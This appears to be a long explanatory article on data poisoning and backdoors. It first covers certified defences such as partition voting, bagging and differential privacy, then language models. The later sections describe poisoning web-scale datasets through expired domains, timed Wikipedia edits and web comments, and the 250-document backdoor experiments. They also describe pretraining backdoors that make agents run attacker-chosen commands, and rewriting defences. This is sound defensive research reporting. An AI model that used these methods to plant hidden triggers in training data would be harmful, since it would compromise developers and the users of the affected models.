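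| True labels close to | What removal needs | What learning from scratch needs | Growth of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A linear function | queries only, their number independent of $n$ | on the order of $n$ labelled examples | order $n$ |
| A linear function plus harmless random noise | queries and labelled examples | on the order of $n$ labelled examples | order $n^{0.9}$ |
| A polynomial of degree $d$ | queries only, in proportion to $d$ | at least about $n^d$ labelled examples | order $(nd^2)^d$ |
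| A yes-or-no function of degree $\log n$ | queries and labelled examples, polynomial time | time of about $n^{\log n}$ with a known method | constant factor |

The last row includes decision trees of depth at most $\log n$. For the functions in this row, the method produces a whole clean model, whereas the others clean one prediction at a time. But the supplied model must be wrong on at most on the order of $1/n^2$ of inputs, or about one in 10,000 for 100 features.

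The customer doesn't have to trust the supplied model and can easily check its average accuracy on fresh examples. Security depends on the true labels belonging to one of these classes and on the inputs following a known distribution, which is uniform in these theorems. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that similar methods could eventually protect real-world models.

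## What can be guaranteed against every attack of a given size?

A certificate is a proof that no attack up to a stated size can change a prediction. The 2017 bounds for outlier filters limited only the average error, and only if training and test data came from the same distribution. A certificate for a single prediction doesn't need that assumption, and it also covers attacks not yet invented. Most certification methods rely on a vote among many models.

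### One example, one vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, split the training data into $k$ disjoint parts, train a separate model on each part, and let the majority decide. Each example belongs to one part, so inserting or deleting it can change only one model and therefore only one vote. If the leading class has $n_1$ votes, the runner-up has $n_2$ and ties go to the leader, the prediction survives

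$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2}{2} \right\rfloor$$

insertions or deletions.

Suppose 250 models vote, with 160 votes for "stop sign", 70 for "speed limit" and 20 for other classes. In the worst case, each insertion or deletion of a training example switches one vote from "stop sign" to "speed limit". After 45 such changes the count is 115 to 115 and "stop sign" still wins the tie, but one more would reverse the result. Each replacement deletes one example and inserts another, possibly in a different part, so it can switch two votes. The prediction is therefore guaranteed against only 22 replacements.

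The proof depends on how the developer divides the data. If the parts were consecutive blocks of a list, inserting one image at the top would push an image from every block into the next and could change every model. Levine and Feizi instead add up each image's pixel values, divide the sum by $k$, and use the remainder to choose the image's part, so the choice depends on that image alone. They also sort the examples within each part and fix the random numbers used in training, so that the same data always produce the same model.

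A developer can use the certificate without knowing the clean data. The formula applies to the training set the developer receives, poisoned or not, and covers every set within 45 insertions or deletions of it. If the attacker stayed within that limit, the clean set is covered, so the prediction is the same one the clean data would have produced. This also holds for an input with a trigger. Wang and Feizi (2023) point out in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* that voting protects against backdoors as long as the trigger doesn't fool models trained on clean data.

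Statisticians use the same idea in an estimator called the median of means. They divide the data into groups, average each group, and take the median of the averages. Suppose 10,000 measurements with variance 1 form 100 groups of 100, so each group average has a standard deviation of 0.1. An attacker who replaces 20 measurements can corrupt at most 20 averages. The attacker does the most damage by raising the 20 lowest averages above the rest, which moves the median to the 70th percentile of the clean averages, an error of about 0.05.

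For a normal sample, the plain median would have a smaller error, about 0.005. But the median of means also works for skewed data such as incomes, unlike the plain median. With more groups, the estimator tolerates more corrupted averages, but each average is noisier because it comes from fewer measurements. Deep Partition Aggregation has the same tradeoff, since more models give a larger voting margin but each is trained on less data.

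### What the vote costs in accuracy and computing time

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the vote classifies correctly and that have a certificate for an attack of a given size. The table gives Levine and Feizi's results, including the attack size at which certified accuracy falls to 50%. GTSRB is a dataset of German traffic sign images in 43 classes. The training times are totals for one graphics processor, though a developer can train the models in parallel.

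| Data | Models | Examples per model | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Insertions or deletions at 50% | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 | 6.6 hours |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 | 13.5 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 | 1.2 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 | 2.4 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none | 5 hours |
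| GTSRB | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 | 2.2 hours |
| GTSRB | 100 | 392 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 | 2.7 hours |

On CIFAR-10 the guarantee is too small to rule out known attacks. It covers nine images, or 0.018% of the training set, while Turner and colleagues planted a backdoor with about 75 images and gradient matching typically used 500. The vote is also less accurate, at 70% compared with about 95% for an ordinary network. The guarantee is cautious in one respect, because it allows for a separate attack on every test image, whereas a real attacker has to choose one poisoned set for all of them.

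Certificates are much larger if the attacker can change only the labels. The developer can then trust the images, learn a representation from all of them without labels, and divide only the labels among the models. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, this raised the figure to 392 label flips with 89.0% accuracy. On the traffic signs, 400 models reached 176 flips with 95.8% accuracy.

Training many models doesn't have to take longer than training one. A layer's computing time grows roughly with the square of its width, so Wang and Feizi divided the width of each network by $\sqrt k$. On a version of ImageNet with 64-by-64-pixel images, one wide network took 5.3 hours to train, and 16 narrower ones took 2.9 hours in total. Prediction was slower, taking 78 seconds instead of 14 for 50,000 images, because every model has to process every image. But 16 models can certify a prediction against at most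 eight insertions or deletions in a training set of 1.28 million images.

Later work has changed how training examples are assigned to models. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each example to train several models in a fixed pattern, which gives larger certificates than dividing the data into separate parts. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends the method to networks of linked objects, where the developer must count how many parts one altered object can reach.

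### Measuring how hard each vote is to change

The basic certificate assumes that one poisoned point is enough to change a model's vote. This is often far too pessimistic, especially when each model has learned from thousands of examples. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many label flips it would take to change each vote, then finds the fewest flips that would change the ensemble's prediction. Suppose ten models vote 8 to 2 and each vote takes 60 flips to change. The attacker has to change four votes, so the basic certificate covers only three flips. Changing four votes would take 240 flips, so the prediction survives 239.

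They can calculate the cost of a vote exactly for a support vector machine with strong enough regularisation. Every training example then has the full weight $C$ whatever its label, and the sign of

$$\sum_i y_i K(x_i, x)$$

decides the prediction for an input $x$, where $K$ measures similarity. Flipping a label changes the sum by twice that example's term, so the attacker's best plan is to flip the most influential labels first. If the sum is 30 and no term is larger than 0.5, changing the prediction takes at least 30 flips. The method carries over to neural networks because training an infinitely wide network is mathematically equivalent to using a particular kernel.

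With a related kind of regression on CIFAR-10, ten models certified a median of 219 label flips, while 1,000 models certified 173. On MNIST, 12 models certified 356 flips and 1,200 certified 82. A single model often had higher certified accuracy than a vote among many, and on CIFAR-10 some of its predictions withstood 1,000 flips, or 2% of the labels.

These results show that dividing the data can waste robustness the learner already has. But Levine and Feizi's median of 392 flips on CIFAR-10 is still higher, even though they counted all test images and Mohgaonkar and colleagues counted only correctly classified ones. The new certificates also cover only label flips, and they are exact only for infinitely wide networks.

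### Random samples and random noise

Bagging trains each model on a random sample of the data instead of dividing the data once. In 2020 Jia and colleagues showed how to derive certificates from it. Suppose an attacker has replaced 50 of 50,000 examples and each model learns from 500 random draws. A sample then misses all the poisoned points with probability $0.999^{500} \approx 0.61$, so poisoning can affect at most 39% of the votes. In the worst case, all of those votes move from the leader to the runner-up and the lead shrinks by 79 percentage points. A vote of 95% to 3% would still have the same winner. With samples of 100, the lead would shrink by at most 19 points, but each model would learn much less.

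In bagging, the vote shares are averages over all possible samples, which are far too many to train on. The developer estimates the shares from hundreds or thousands of models, so the certificate holds only with high confidence, whereas the certificate from disjoint parts is certain. Levine and Feizi report that bagging also gave smaller median certificates on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

Rosenfeld and colleagues defend against label-flipping attacks by flipping each training label at random with a fixed probability and taking the most common prediction over all the resulting models. If that probability is 40%, an attacker who flips a label makes any given noisy version of it at most $0.6/0.4 = 1.5$ times as likely. Each malicious flip can therefore multiply the chance of any outcome by at most 1.5. If 95% of the models agree, five malicious flips can raise the share that disagree from 5% to at most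 $5\% \times 1.5^5 \approx 38\%$, so the majority prediction does not change.

For linear classifiers, Rosenfeld and colleagues computed the result with a formula, without training an ensemble. On CIFAR-10, they certified at least half the test images against 175 label flips. On MNIST, the number of flips was below 200, and accuracy was below 60% even on clean data.

Weber and colleagues add normally distributed noise to every training image. The noise hides small changes, but the guarantee holds only up to a limit on the total $\ell_2$ change to the whole training set. For the 13,007 images of 1s and 7s, Levine and Feizi report that the largest certified limit was a distance of two pixels. If an attacker changes $m$ images by a distance $b$ each, the total is $b\sqrt m$, so changing four images by one pixel each would reach that limit.

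### Differential privacy

Differential privacy was designed to stop a published result from revealing any one person's data, but it also limits what any one person's data can do to the result. Let $M(D)$ be the random outcome of training on a data set $D$, and let $D'$ differ from $D$ in one example. Training is differentially private with parameters $\kappa$ and $\delta$ if, for every set $B$ of outcomes,

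$$\Pr[M(D)\in B] \;\le\; e^{\kappa}\,\Pr[M(D')\in B] + \delta.$$

When $\delta = 0$, changing $r$ examples multiplies or divides any probability by at most $e^{r\kappa}$. A class predicted with probability $p_1$ therefore stays ahead of one with probability $p_2$ as long as

$$r < \frac{\ln(p_1/p_2)}{2\kappa}.$$

With $p_1 = 90\%$, $p_2 = 5\%$ and $\kappa = 0.1$, the prediction survives 14 changed examples.

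The usual method for differentially private training, DP-SGD, caps the length of each example's gradient and adds random noise at every step. The cap applies to the whole gradient, so it limits the influence of examples with extreme features, which Huber's loss does not. However, the noise lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs, as it did in the tests of gradient matching.

A backdoor attacker changes the test input as well as the training data, so a certificate has to account for both. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) adds noise during training and at prediction time. For each stage, it calculates the smallest $\delta$ that works for each value of $\kappa$, instead of using a single pair of $\kappa$ and $\delta$, and combines the two resulting curves numerically. Earlier certificates based on differential privacy used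 coarser measures and gave weaker guarantees.

One application trains $k$ models on disjoint parts of the training data, then adds noise to the test input and picks one of the models at random for each prediction. If the attacker has poisoned $r$ of the parts, the chance of picking an affected model is at most $r/k$. If an unaffected model is picked, the attacker can rely only on the trigger, and the noise limits its effect. The developer can train the models once and use them for any number of certificates.

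### Limits on count, features, labels and test input

The methods based on sampling or noise each use only part of what a defender may know about the attacker. Bagging uses the number of poisoned points but assumes that a single poisoned point ruins any model trained on it, even if the attacker changed that point only slightly. Noise on the features uses the size of the changes but keeps every poisoned point in the training set.

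Rose and Oprea combine the two. Their attacker has four separate limits: the number of examples replaced, the change to each one's features, the change to its label, and the change to the test input. The defence draws a random sample of the training data, adds noise to the features, the labels or both, and adds noise to the test input. It repeats this many times and takes a vote.

To obtain a certificate, they measure how much the attacker can change the distribution of these noisy data sets. If $\nu$ is the distribution from clean data and $\nu'$ the one from poisoned data, an $f$-divergence between them is

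$$D_f(\nu'\,\|\,\nu) = \mathbb{E}_{\nu}\!\left[f\!\left(\frac{d\nu'}{d\nu}\right)\right],$$

where $d\nu'/d\nu$ is the ratio of their probabilities and $f$ is a convex function with $f(1)=0$. Different choices of $f$ give different measures of distance, and $f(u) = |u-1|/2$ gives the total variation distance. The sampling makes a direct calculation impractical, because there are $n^k$ possible samples of $k$ draws from $n$ examples. But the limit on the attacker's effect depends only on how many poisoned points a sample contains, so Rose and Oprea group the samples by that number.

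Suppose the attacker replaces $m$ examples, each within an $\ell_2$ distance $b$ of the original, and changes the test input by at most $t$. With normal noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ on the features, the divergence is at most

$$\sum_{s=0}^{k} \binom{k}{s}\Big(\frac mn\Big)^{s}\Big(1-\frac mn\Big)^{k-s}\; \delta_f\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{s\,b^2 + t^2}}{\sigma}\right).$$

Here $\delta_f(r)$ is the divergence between two normal distributions $r$ standard deviations apart. For the total variation distance it equals $2\Phi(r/2)-1$.

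The next table applies this formula to the case where an attacker has replaced 1% of the data, with samples of 100 and $\sigma = 1$. The prediction is safe if the leader's share of the vote exceeds the runner-up's by more than twice the divergence.

| Limits on the attacker | Total variation distance | Lead required |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on features, test input unchanged | 0.63 | 1.27 |
| $b=2$, test input unchanged | 0.48 | 0.96 |
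| $b=1$, test input unchanged | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| $b=1$, trigger of size $t=1$ | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Bagging alone, in the first row, certifies nothing here because a lead cannot exceed 1. Limiting each change to a distance of 1 makes a certificate possible, but adding a trigger of the same size makes it impossible again. Total variation is the simplest choice of divergence, and Rose and Oprea use others that give the best certificate obtainable from the same information.

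In their experiments on the MNIST digits 1 and 7, the attacker could change each poisoned image and the test image by an $\ell_2$ distance of 1. With 2% of the training data poisoned, the method certified correct predictions on more than 45% of test images. Weber and colleagues' method certified almost no predictions once more than 0.5% of the data was poisoned. When the attacker could change labels as well as features but not the test image, some predictions on the same digits could still be certified with 3.5% of the data poisoned. Adding noise to the labels helped only in tasks with two classes, because with more classes it destroyed too much of the information the models learn from.

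The benefit of limiting each change disappears quickly as the limit grows. On all ten MNIST digits, certificates for a distance of 2 were hardly better than those for unlimited changes. For CIFAR-10, Rose and Oprea allowed backdoor attackers a distance of 0.5. The certificates don't cover the standard perturbation budget of 8 brightness levels per value, which amounts to a distance of 1.74 if pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual. The method also requires training 10,000 models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10.

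### The lethal dose conjecture

The MNIST certificates are much larger than those for CIFAR-10, and MNIST is also much easier to learn. A network trained on 20 digits was right about half the time, while on CIFAR-10 a network needed about 1,000 images to do slightly better. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, propose that the two facts are connected. They conjecture that if the best possible learner needs $n$ clean examples to classify a given input correctly, no defence with $N$ training examples can tolerate more than on the order of $N/n$ poisoned points.

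Voting comes close to this limit. A developer with $N$ examples can train about $N/n$ models that are each probably right, and an attacker has to change a fixed share of their votes. So if the conjecture is true, a better defence would require a learner that needs fewer examples. Wang and colleagues tested this by improving the random changes, such as crops, made to each model's training pictures. This doubled the certified attack size on CIFAR-10 and tripled it on the traffic signs, without lowering accuracy.

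They prove the conjecture for two extreme kinds of problem. In the easiest, a perfect representation already sorts the inputs into $k$ groups, and the learner only has to learn each group's label. This takes on the order of $k$ examples, and an attacker can prevent it by poisoning a share of order $1/k$, for instance by swapping two groups' labels. Telling 1s from 7s is probably close to this case. Using a version of their method designed for label flips, Levine and Feizi certified 95.5% of the test images against 5,952 flips among 13,007 labels, or 46%.

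In the hardest kind of problem, there are $m$ equally common inputs with unrelated labels, so the learner has to memorise each label. This takes on the order of $m$ examples, and poisoning a share of order $1/m$ of the training data is enough to defeat any defence. Wang and colleagues also report the same relationship for classes that follow normal distributions.

The more general argument is weaker. Suppose a learner must tell apart two distributions at total variation distance $\Delta$. An attacker can make them look identical by changing a share $\Delta$ of the data, and the learner needs at least on the order of $1/\Delta$ clean examples to tell them apart. This is consistent with the conjecture but does not prove it, because the learner may need many more examples.

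The share of poison a learner can tolerate is not always inversely proportional to the number of clean examples it needs. Noisy labels are an exception. If an input's correct label appears on 51% of its training examples and a wrong one on 49%, the majority label is right 90% of the time once there are about 4,100 clean examples. In a much larger training set, however, an attacker has to add false labels equal to about 2% of the data to overturn the majority, far more than one in 4,100. If the correct label's share is 50.1%, the learner needs a hundred times as many examples, but the tolerable share of poison falls only tenfold, to 0.2%. In such cases, dividing the data also makes the learner less robust than it could be, as it did for the median of means on normal data and for the models that Mohgaonkar and colleagues tested.

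The conjecture is about one input at a time because some inputs take many more examples to learn than others. A handwritten 1 is usually easier than a 6 or an 8, which resemble other digits. Rare cases are the hardest to protect when the rest of the data don't indicate their labels. If such a case makes up one in 10,000 of a training set of 50,000, it has about five examples, and an attacker can cancel them with five false ones or, with write access, delete them. A vote among 250 models doesn't help, because at most five of the models were trained on an example of the case and the others have no basis for labeling it. Collecting ten times as much data with the same mixture would give about 50 examples of the case, so the attacker would need about 50 false ones, which is still only one in 10,000 of the whole set.

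## How many poisoned documents does a large language model need?

A large language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text its developers collected, mostly from the web. This stage, called pretraining, uses hundreds of billions of tokens or more. Developers then fine-tune the model on a much smaller set of examples so that it answers questions and refuses harmful requests. Nobody can read all the pretraining text, and most of it comes from strangers. Larger training sets make poisoning harder if an attacker has to control a fixed share of the text, but easier if a fixed number of documents is enough, because there are more places to put them.

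### Getting into the data

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined ten popular datasets and found two weaknesses. One affects large image collections such as LAION-400M, which consist of web addresses and captions, so each developer has to download the images afresh. Some of the domains have expired since the collection appeared, and whoever buys one controls what later downloads from it contain. An attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M for about $60. The researchers bought a few expired domains, served no images from them, and counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

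Some attacks work even when a very small share of the training data is poisoned. Researchers replaced 1,000 pictures in a private copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the total, and trained a model on the result. In 60% of attempts, the model gave a chosen picture the wrong label that the attacker intended.

The other weakness affects collections that copy a public site at predictable times. Wikipedia's volunteers usually undo a malicious edit within minutes, but a copy made before they do keeps it permanently. Carlini and colleagues estimated from past editing records that well-timed edits could have altered 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles in one copy. They made no edits, and they expect bans and limits on editing would keep a real attacker below this figure.

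How much this matters for a language model depends on how much of its training text comes from Wikipedia. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) reports that Wikipedia makes up 4.3% of one open pretraining set, so an attacker could poison about 0.27% of the whole set through Wikipedia alone. In Dolma 3, a more recent set, Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents.

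Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, therefore looked at the rest of the web, where readers can often post comments under a page. They found comments on 3.4% of about 182,000 crawled pages. When they replaced those comments with poisoned text in stored copies of the pages, the software that extracts plain text kept it 71.9% of the time. Standard filters for language and quality then kept 5.5% of the pages. The chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds is therefore

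$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013.$$

At that rate, getting 250 documents into the training set takes about 190,000 attempts. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million and consider this feasible with automated posting. However, the experiment replaced comments that websites had already accepted, so it did not measure how many new comments moderators would delete.

Owners of picture collections can prevent the expired-domain attack by publishing a cryptographic hash of each picture, a short code that changes if the file does. The owners of six collections did so after Carlini and colleagues contacted them. However, pictures whose files have changed for harmless reasons also fail the check. One collection from 2018 had 3.3 million pictures, of which 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their original hashes. Wikipedia could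 hold each copy back for a day and include the corrections made in the meantime. The open web has no trusted original to compare with.

### The 250-document experiment

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) directly tests whether the number or the share of poisoned documents matters. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, planted a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. This backdoor does little harm, and researchers can measure its effect during pretraining, before the model has learned to follow instructions. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens.

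The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio that makes efficient use of computing power. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half as much text and on twice as much, so the training sets ranged from 6 to 260 billion tokens. They tested each combination of model size and training set with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, inserted at random positions. They trained three models for each setup, 72 in total.

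Souly and colleagues counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. Perplexity measures how hard a text is to predict. A perplexity of 100 means that each token is as hard to predict as a random choice among 100 equally likely tokens. The table shows the main runs, with the poisoned share calculated from an average of 1,680 tokens per poisoned document.

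| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned share with 250 documents | 100 documents | 250 documents | 500 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | fails | succeeds | succeeds |

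With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size. The backdoor also appeared after each model had seen about the same number of poisoned documents, regardless of how much clean text came between them.

The number of poisoned documents needed is best described as "near-constant", because the experiment cannot show that it is exactly constant. At every model size the threshold lies between 100 and 250 documents, so it could have risen by a factor of up to 2.5 between the smallest and largest models without changing any entry in the table. But if the threshold were a fixed share of the training data, it would have risen more than twentyfold, as the clean data did.

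In a second set of tests, Souly and colleagues taught a model a different behaviour, switching from English to German after a trigger. They started with Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from halfway through its pretraining. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended on the number of poisoned examples. When they put many poisoned examples in the same training step, the model needed more of them in total. They suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data.

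The pattern also held in fine-tuning. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to obey harmful requests only when the trigger was present. Increasing the training data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed. A formula fitted to the results implies that the number needed for 80% success rises from about 30 to about 34, though other formulas fit about as well. GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service, needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to learn the switch to German at every size of data set. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, had a much larger effect than the size of the data set. Raising it sixteenfold reduced the number from 90 to 20.

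Independent support so far comes from fine-tuning. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) varied the amounts of poisoned and clean data separately in 161 runs and found that fewer than 750 poisoned examples never produced a backdoor, whatever their share of the data. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), a model with 7 billion parameters needed fewer poisoned examples than one with 1.5 billion, although many of the results for the larger model come from a single run. The thresholds in these studies range from fewer than 20 poisoned examples to at least 750, so the figure of 250 is a result for one behaviour and one way of training.

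### When the contamination fraction tends to zero

Guarantees in robust statistics depend on the contamination fraction $\varepsilon$, which shrinks towards zero as the data grow if the number of poisoned documents stays constant. In the model with 13 billion parameters, the backdoor worked every time even though $\varepsilon$, counted in tokens, was only about 0.0000016. Contamination of that size moves the median of a normal sample by about two millionths of a standard deviation. Even for data with heavy tails, the spectral filter's error would be of the order of a thousandth of a standard deviation.

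The theorems are still correct, but $\varepsilon$ is the contaminated fraction of the whole training set, while the backdoor depends only on the documents that contain the trigger. The attacker wrote all of those, so the contamination fraction among them is 100%, and adding clean text without the trigger does not reduce it.

In the least-squares spam filter described earlier, the weight on an invented word does not depend on the number of clean messages if the penalty is fixed. This is a possible explanation, not proof. Language model pretraining suggests a similar explanation. A model usually trains on each document once, in a small batch with others. How much a poisoned document changes the parameters in that step depends on the batch size and the learning rate, not on the size of the whole training set. More clean text adds steps in which the backdoor could fade, but few of those steps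 involve the trigger. Souly and colleagues found that continued clean training weakened the German backdoor, though slowly. They also suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset some of the dilution.

These results do not contradict the lethal dose conjecture, because the conjecture concerns the best possible defence and these experiments used ordinary training. But the known certified defences are far from practical here. To guarantee an answer against 250 inserted documents by voting, a developer would need at least 500 separately trained models that all agreed, each trained on at most 0.2% of the text.

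### Does the backdoor survive later training?

People rarely use a model straight after pretraining, so a backdoor matters mainly if it survives the training that follows. Zhang and colleagues tested whether backdoors do, a year before the 250-document study. They pretrained five models, with 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then trained the models on examples of good answers, followed by pairs of better and worse answers.

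Three of the four attacks left a measurable effect. Two used a trigger that could still make the models produce gibberish, in some cases for every prompt, or repeat text that was supposed to stay private. A third used no trigger and made the models favour certain products or false facts. The fourth was meant to make the models obey harmful requests when the trigger appeared, but it left no measurable effect.

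In the earlier study, the gibberish backdoor still survived at a poisoned share of 0.001%. This was 1 million tokens, compared with 420,000 in the 250 documents of Souly and colleagues. Because all the models in the earlier study were trained on the same amount of text, its results are equally consistent with an attack needing a fixed share of the training data or a fixed number of poisoned documents.

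Souly and colleagues say they did not assess whether their backdoors would survive realistic later training, but a small test in their appendix suggests that some would not. They fine-tuned the models that switched to German on German questions with English answers. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 of these examples cut the attack success rate to below 30%, and similar training reduced it almost to zero on Pythia. But these examples directly contradict the planted behaviour, and a developer who did not know about the backdoor would have less reason to include them.

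Model size may also matter, though the evidence conflicts. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over a competitor in models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, the effect was about equally strong at every size. After fine-tuning, the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the effect, while a model with 709 million parameters kept less than 15%. A study of agents found the opposite trend.

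### Backdoors in agents

An agent is a language model that can act, for instance by running commands on a user's computer. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* whether poisoned pretraining text could make an agent run a command chosen by an attacker. They pretrained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens of web text, with up to 0.1% of it poisoned. Later training used only clean data and included practice on command-line tasks.

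The experiments compared a rare trigger string, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent reads, with a trigger made of ordinary text that could occur in the user's own request. They also compared two kinds of poisoned document, which either showed the behaviour in a sample dialogue or described it as a fact in plain prose. The table gives the results for the plain-prose documents, with 0.1% of the text poisoned. An attack counts as successful on a prompt if the agent produces the command at least once in 32 tries.

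| Parameters | Ordinary text as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Allowing 32 tries makes the rates look high. If every prompt were equally vulnerable, a 92.7% success rate over 32 tries would correspond to about 8% per try. Hu and colleagues argue that this lenient measure is appropriate because a deployed agent may encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success.

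Sample dialogues worked much less well. In the largest model, their success rate was 3.2% with the ordinary trigger and zero with the rare one. The researchers suggest that later training on dialogues overwrites a pattern of response, but that the model learns a plain statement as a fact, which training in tool use does not correct. Ordinary tests would miss the backdoor, since the poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard tasks and almost never produced the command without a trigger.

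These results do not show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the text matters, because models of all sizes saw the same amount of text. They do show that the number needed depends on the behaviour being taught. When Hu and colleagues reduced the poison to 2,500 short documents, or 0.0005% of the text, the rare trigger worked on 1.4% of prompts in 32 tries. Souly and colleagues used about as much poisoned text and produced a far stronger backdoor. The 1.4% figure comes from a single run, and a run with twenty times as much poison scored only 0.8%, so chance has a large effect on rates this low.

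The higher success rates in larger models are worrying, but the largest model here had 4 billion parameters, and the largest in the study of company preferences had 1.3 billion. The planted behaviours and the later training also differed between the two studies, so neither trend can safely be extrapolated to the much larger models that companies now sell.

### Filtering and rewriting the text

A developer could try to remove poisoned documents before training. If clean documents average 1,000 tokens, a set of 260 billion tokens contains about 260 million documents, and 250 poisoned ones are about one in a million. A filter can still help without finding them all. Since 100 gibberish documents failed to plant a backdoor, removing 150 of the 250 would probably have been enough to prevent one. However, an attacker who expects a filter that catches 90% can publish 2,500 documents, the number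 needed to leave 250 in place.

Existing filters mostly detect low quality rather than poison. In tests by Graf and colleagues, 5.5% of pages with poisoned comments passed the filters, compared with 7.2% of the same kind of page with its original comments. Most pages in both groups failed, so the result depended much more on the page as a whole than on the poison in it. Gibberish is relatively easy to recognise, but plain prose that states a false fact looks like any other text.

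Developers who rewrite the training text don't have to decide which documents are poisoned. Halloran and Bhatt (2026) tested this on fine-tuning data in *Be Kind, Rewrite*. For each training example, their method looks up similar examples in a trusted collection and gives them to a second language model, which rewrites the original in a safe form. The developer then trains on the rewritten version. An unusual trigger or a harmful answer is unlikely to survive this process word for word.

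They tested the method and other defences against five backdoor attacks on four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. In the table, success rates are averages over all the attacks and models, and the times are for one attack on the largest model.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Total time, minutes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6% | 4.7 |
| Rewriting with trusted examples | 30.7% | 6.5 |
| Rewriting without them | 40.2% | 5.3 |
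| CROW, which changes the training procedure | 68.6% | 9.2 |
| CleanGen, which checks the model's output as it writes | 49.0% | 33.7 |

Rewriting with trusted examples was the best defence on average and added 38.5% to the total time, but an attack success rate of 30.7% is still high. Halloran and Bhatt also prove that the trusted examples make a harmless rewrite more likely, but not by how much.

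The method has not been tested on pretraining data, where it would require considerable computation. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and reading or writing a token takes about two. The rewriting model had 8 billion parameters, so reading one token and writing one in its place takes about 32 billion operations. Training a model with 13 billion parameters takes about 78 billion per token. Rewriting all the data would therefore add about 40% to the computation, even without counting the trusted examples. The percentage would be lower if the model being trained were larger.

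Rewriting also works better against some kinds of poison than others. Graf and colleagues found that it removed gibberish and instructions to repeat text, but about two-thirds of planted claims survived with their meaning intact. Faithful rewriting is meant to preserve meaning, so the plain statements that worked best against agents might also survive.

### Attempts outside the laboratory

Carlini and colleagues searched for signs that someone had already used expired domains to poison a data set. They looked for domains where both the owner and the pictures had changed since the data set appeared. They checked two large data sets, using downloads up to 2022, and found one match, whose new owner was only showing advertisements.

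The best-known suspected attempt to influence language models is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Russian material in many languages. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, estimated that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year, and suggested that it did so partly to influence language models. The following month NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in about a third of NewsGuard's tests.

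Those answers do not prove that anyone poisoned the training data, because many chatbots search the web while composing an answer and can repeat what they find. Some of the answers in NewsGuard's tests linked to the network's articles, which suggests that the chatbots were using live search. A company can block a website from its search results within a day, but a claim learned in training stays in the model's parameters until the company trains it again. To find out whether a claim was learned in training, a tester has to turn off search, and even then a false answer may come from another source that made the same claim.

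Later in 2025, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues found a much smaller effect in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. The chatbots they tested repeated false claims in 5% of answers and referred to the network's sites in 8%. These references appeared mainly in answers to questions that reliable sources had hardly covered. The researchers concluded that gaps in coverage explained the results better than deliberate manipulation of the models did.

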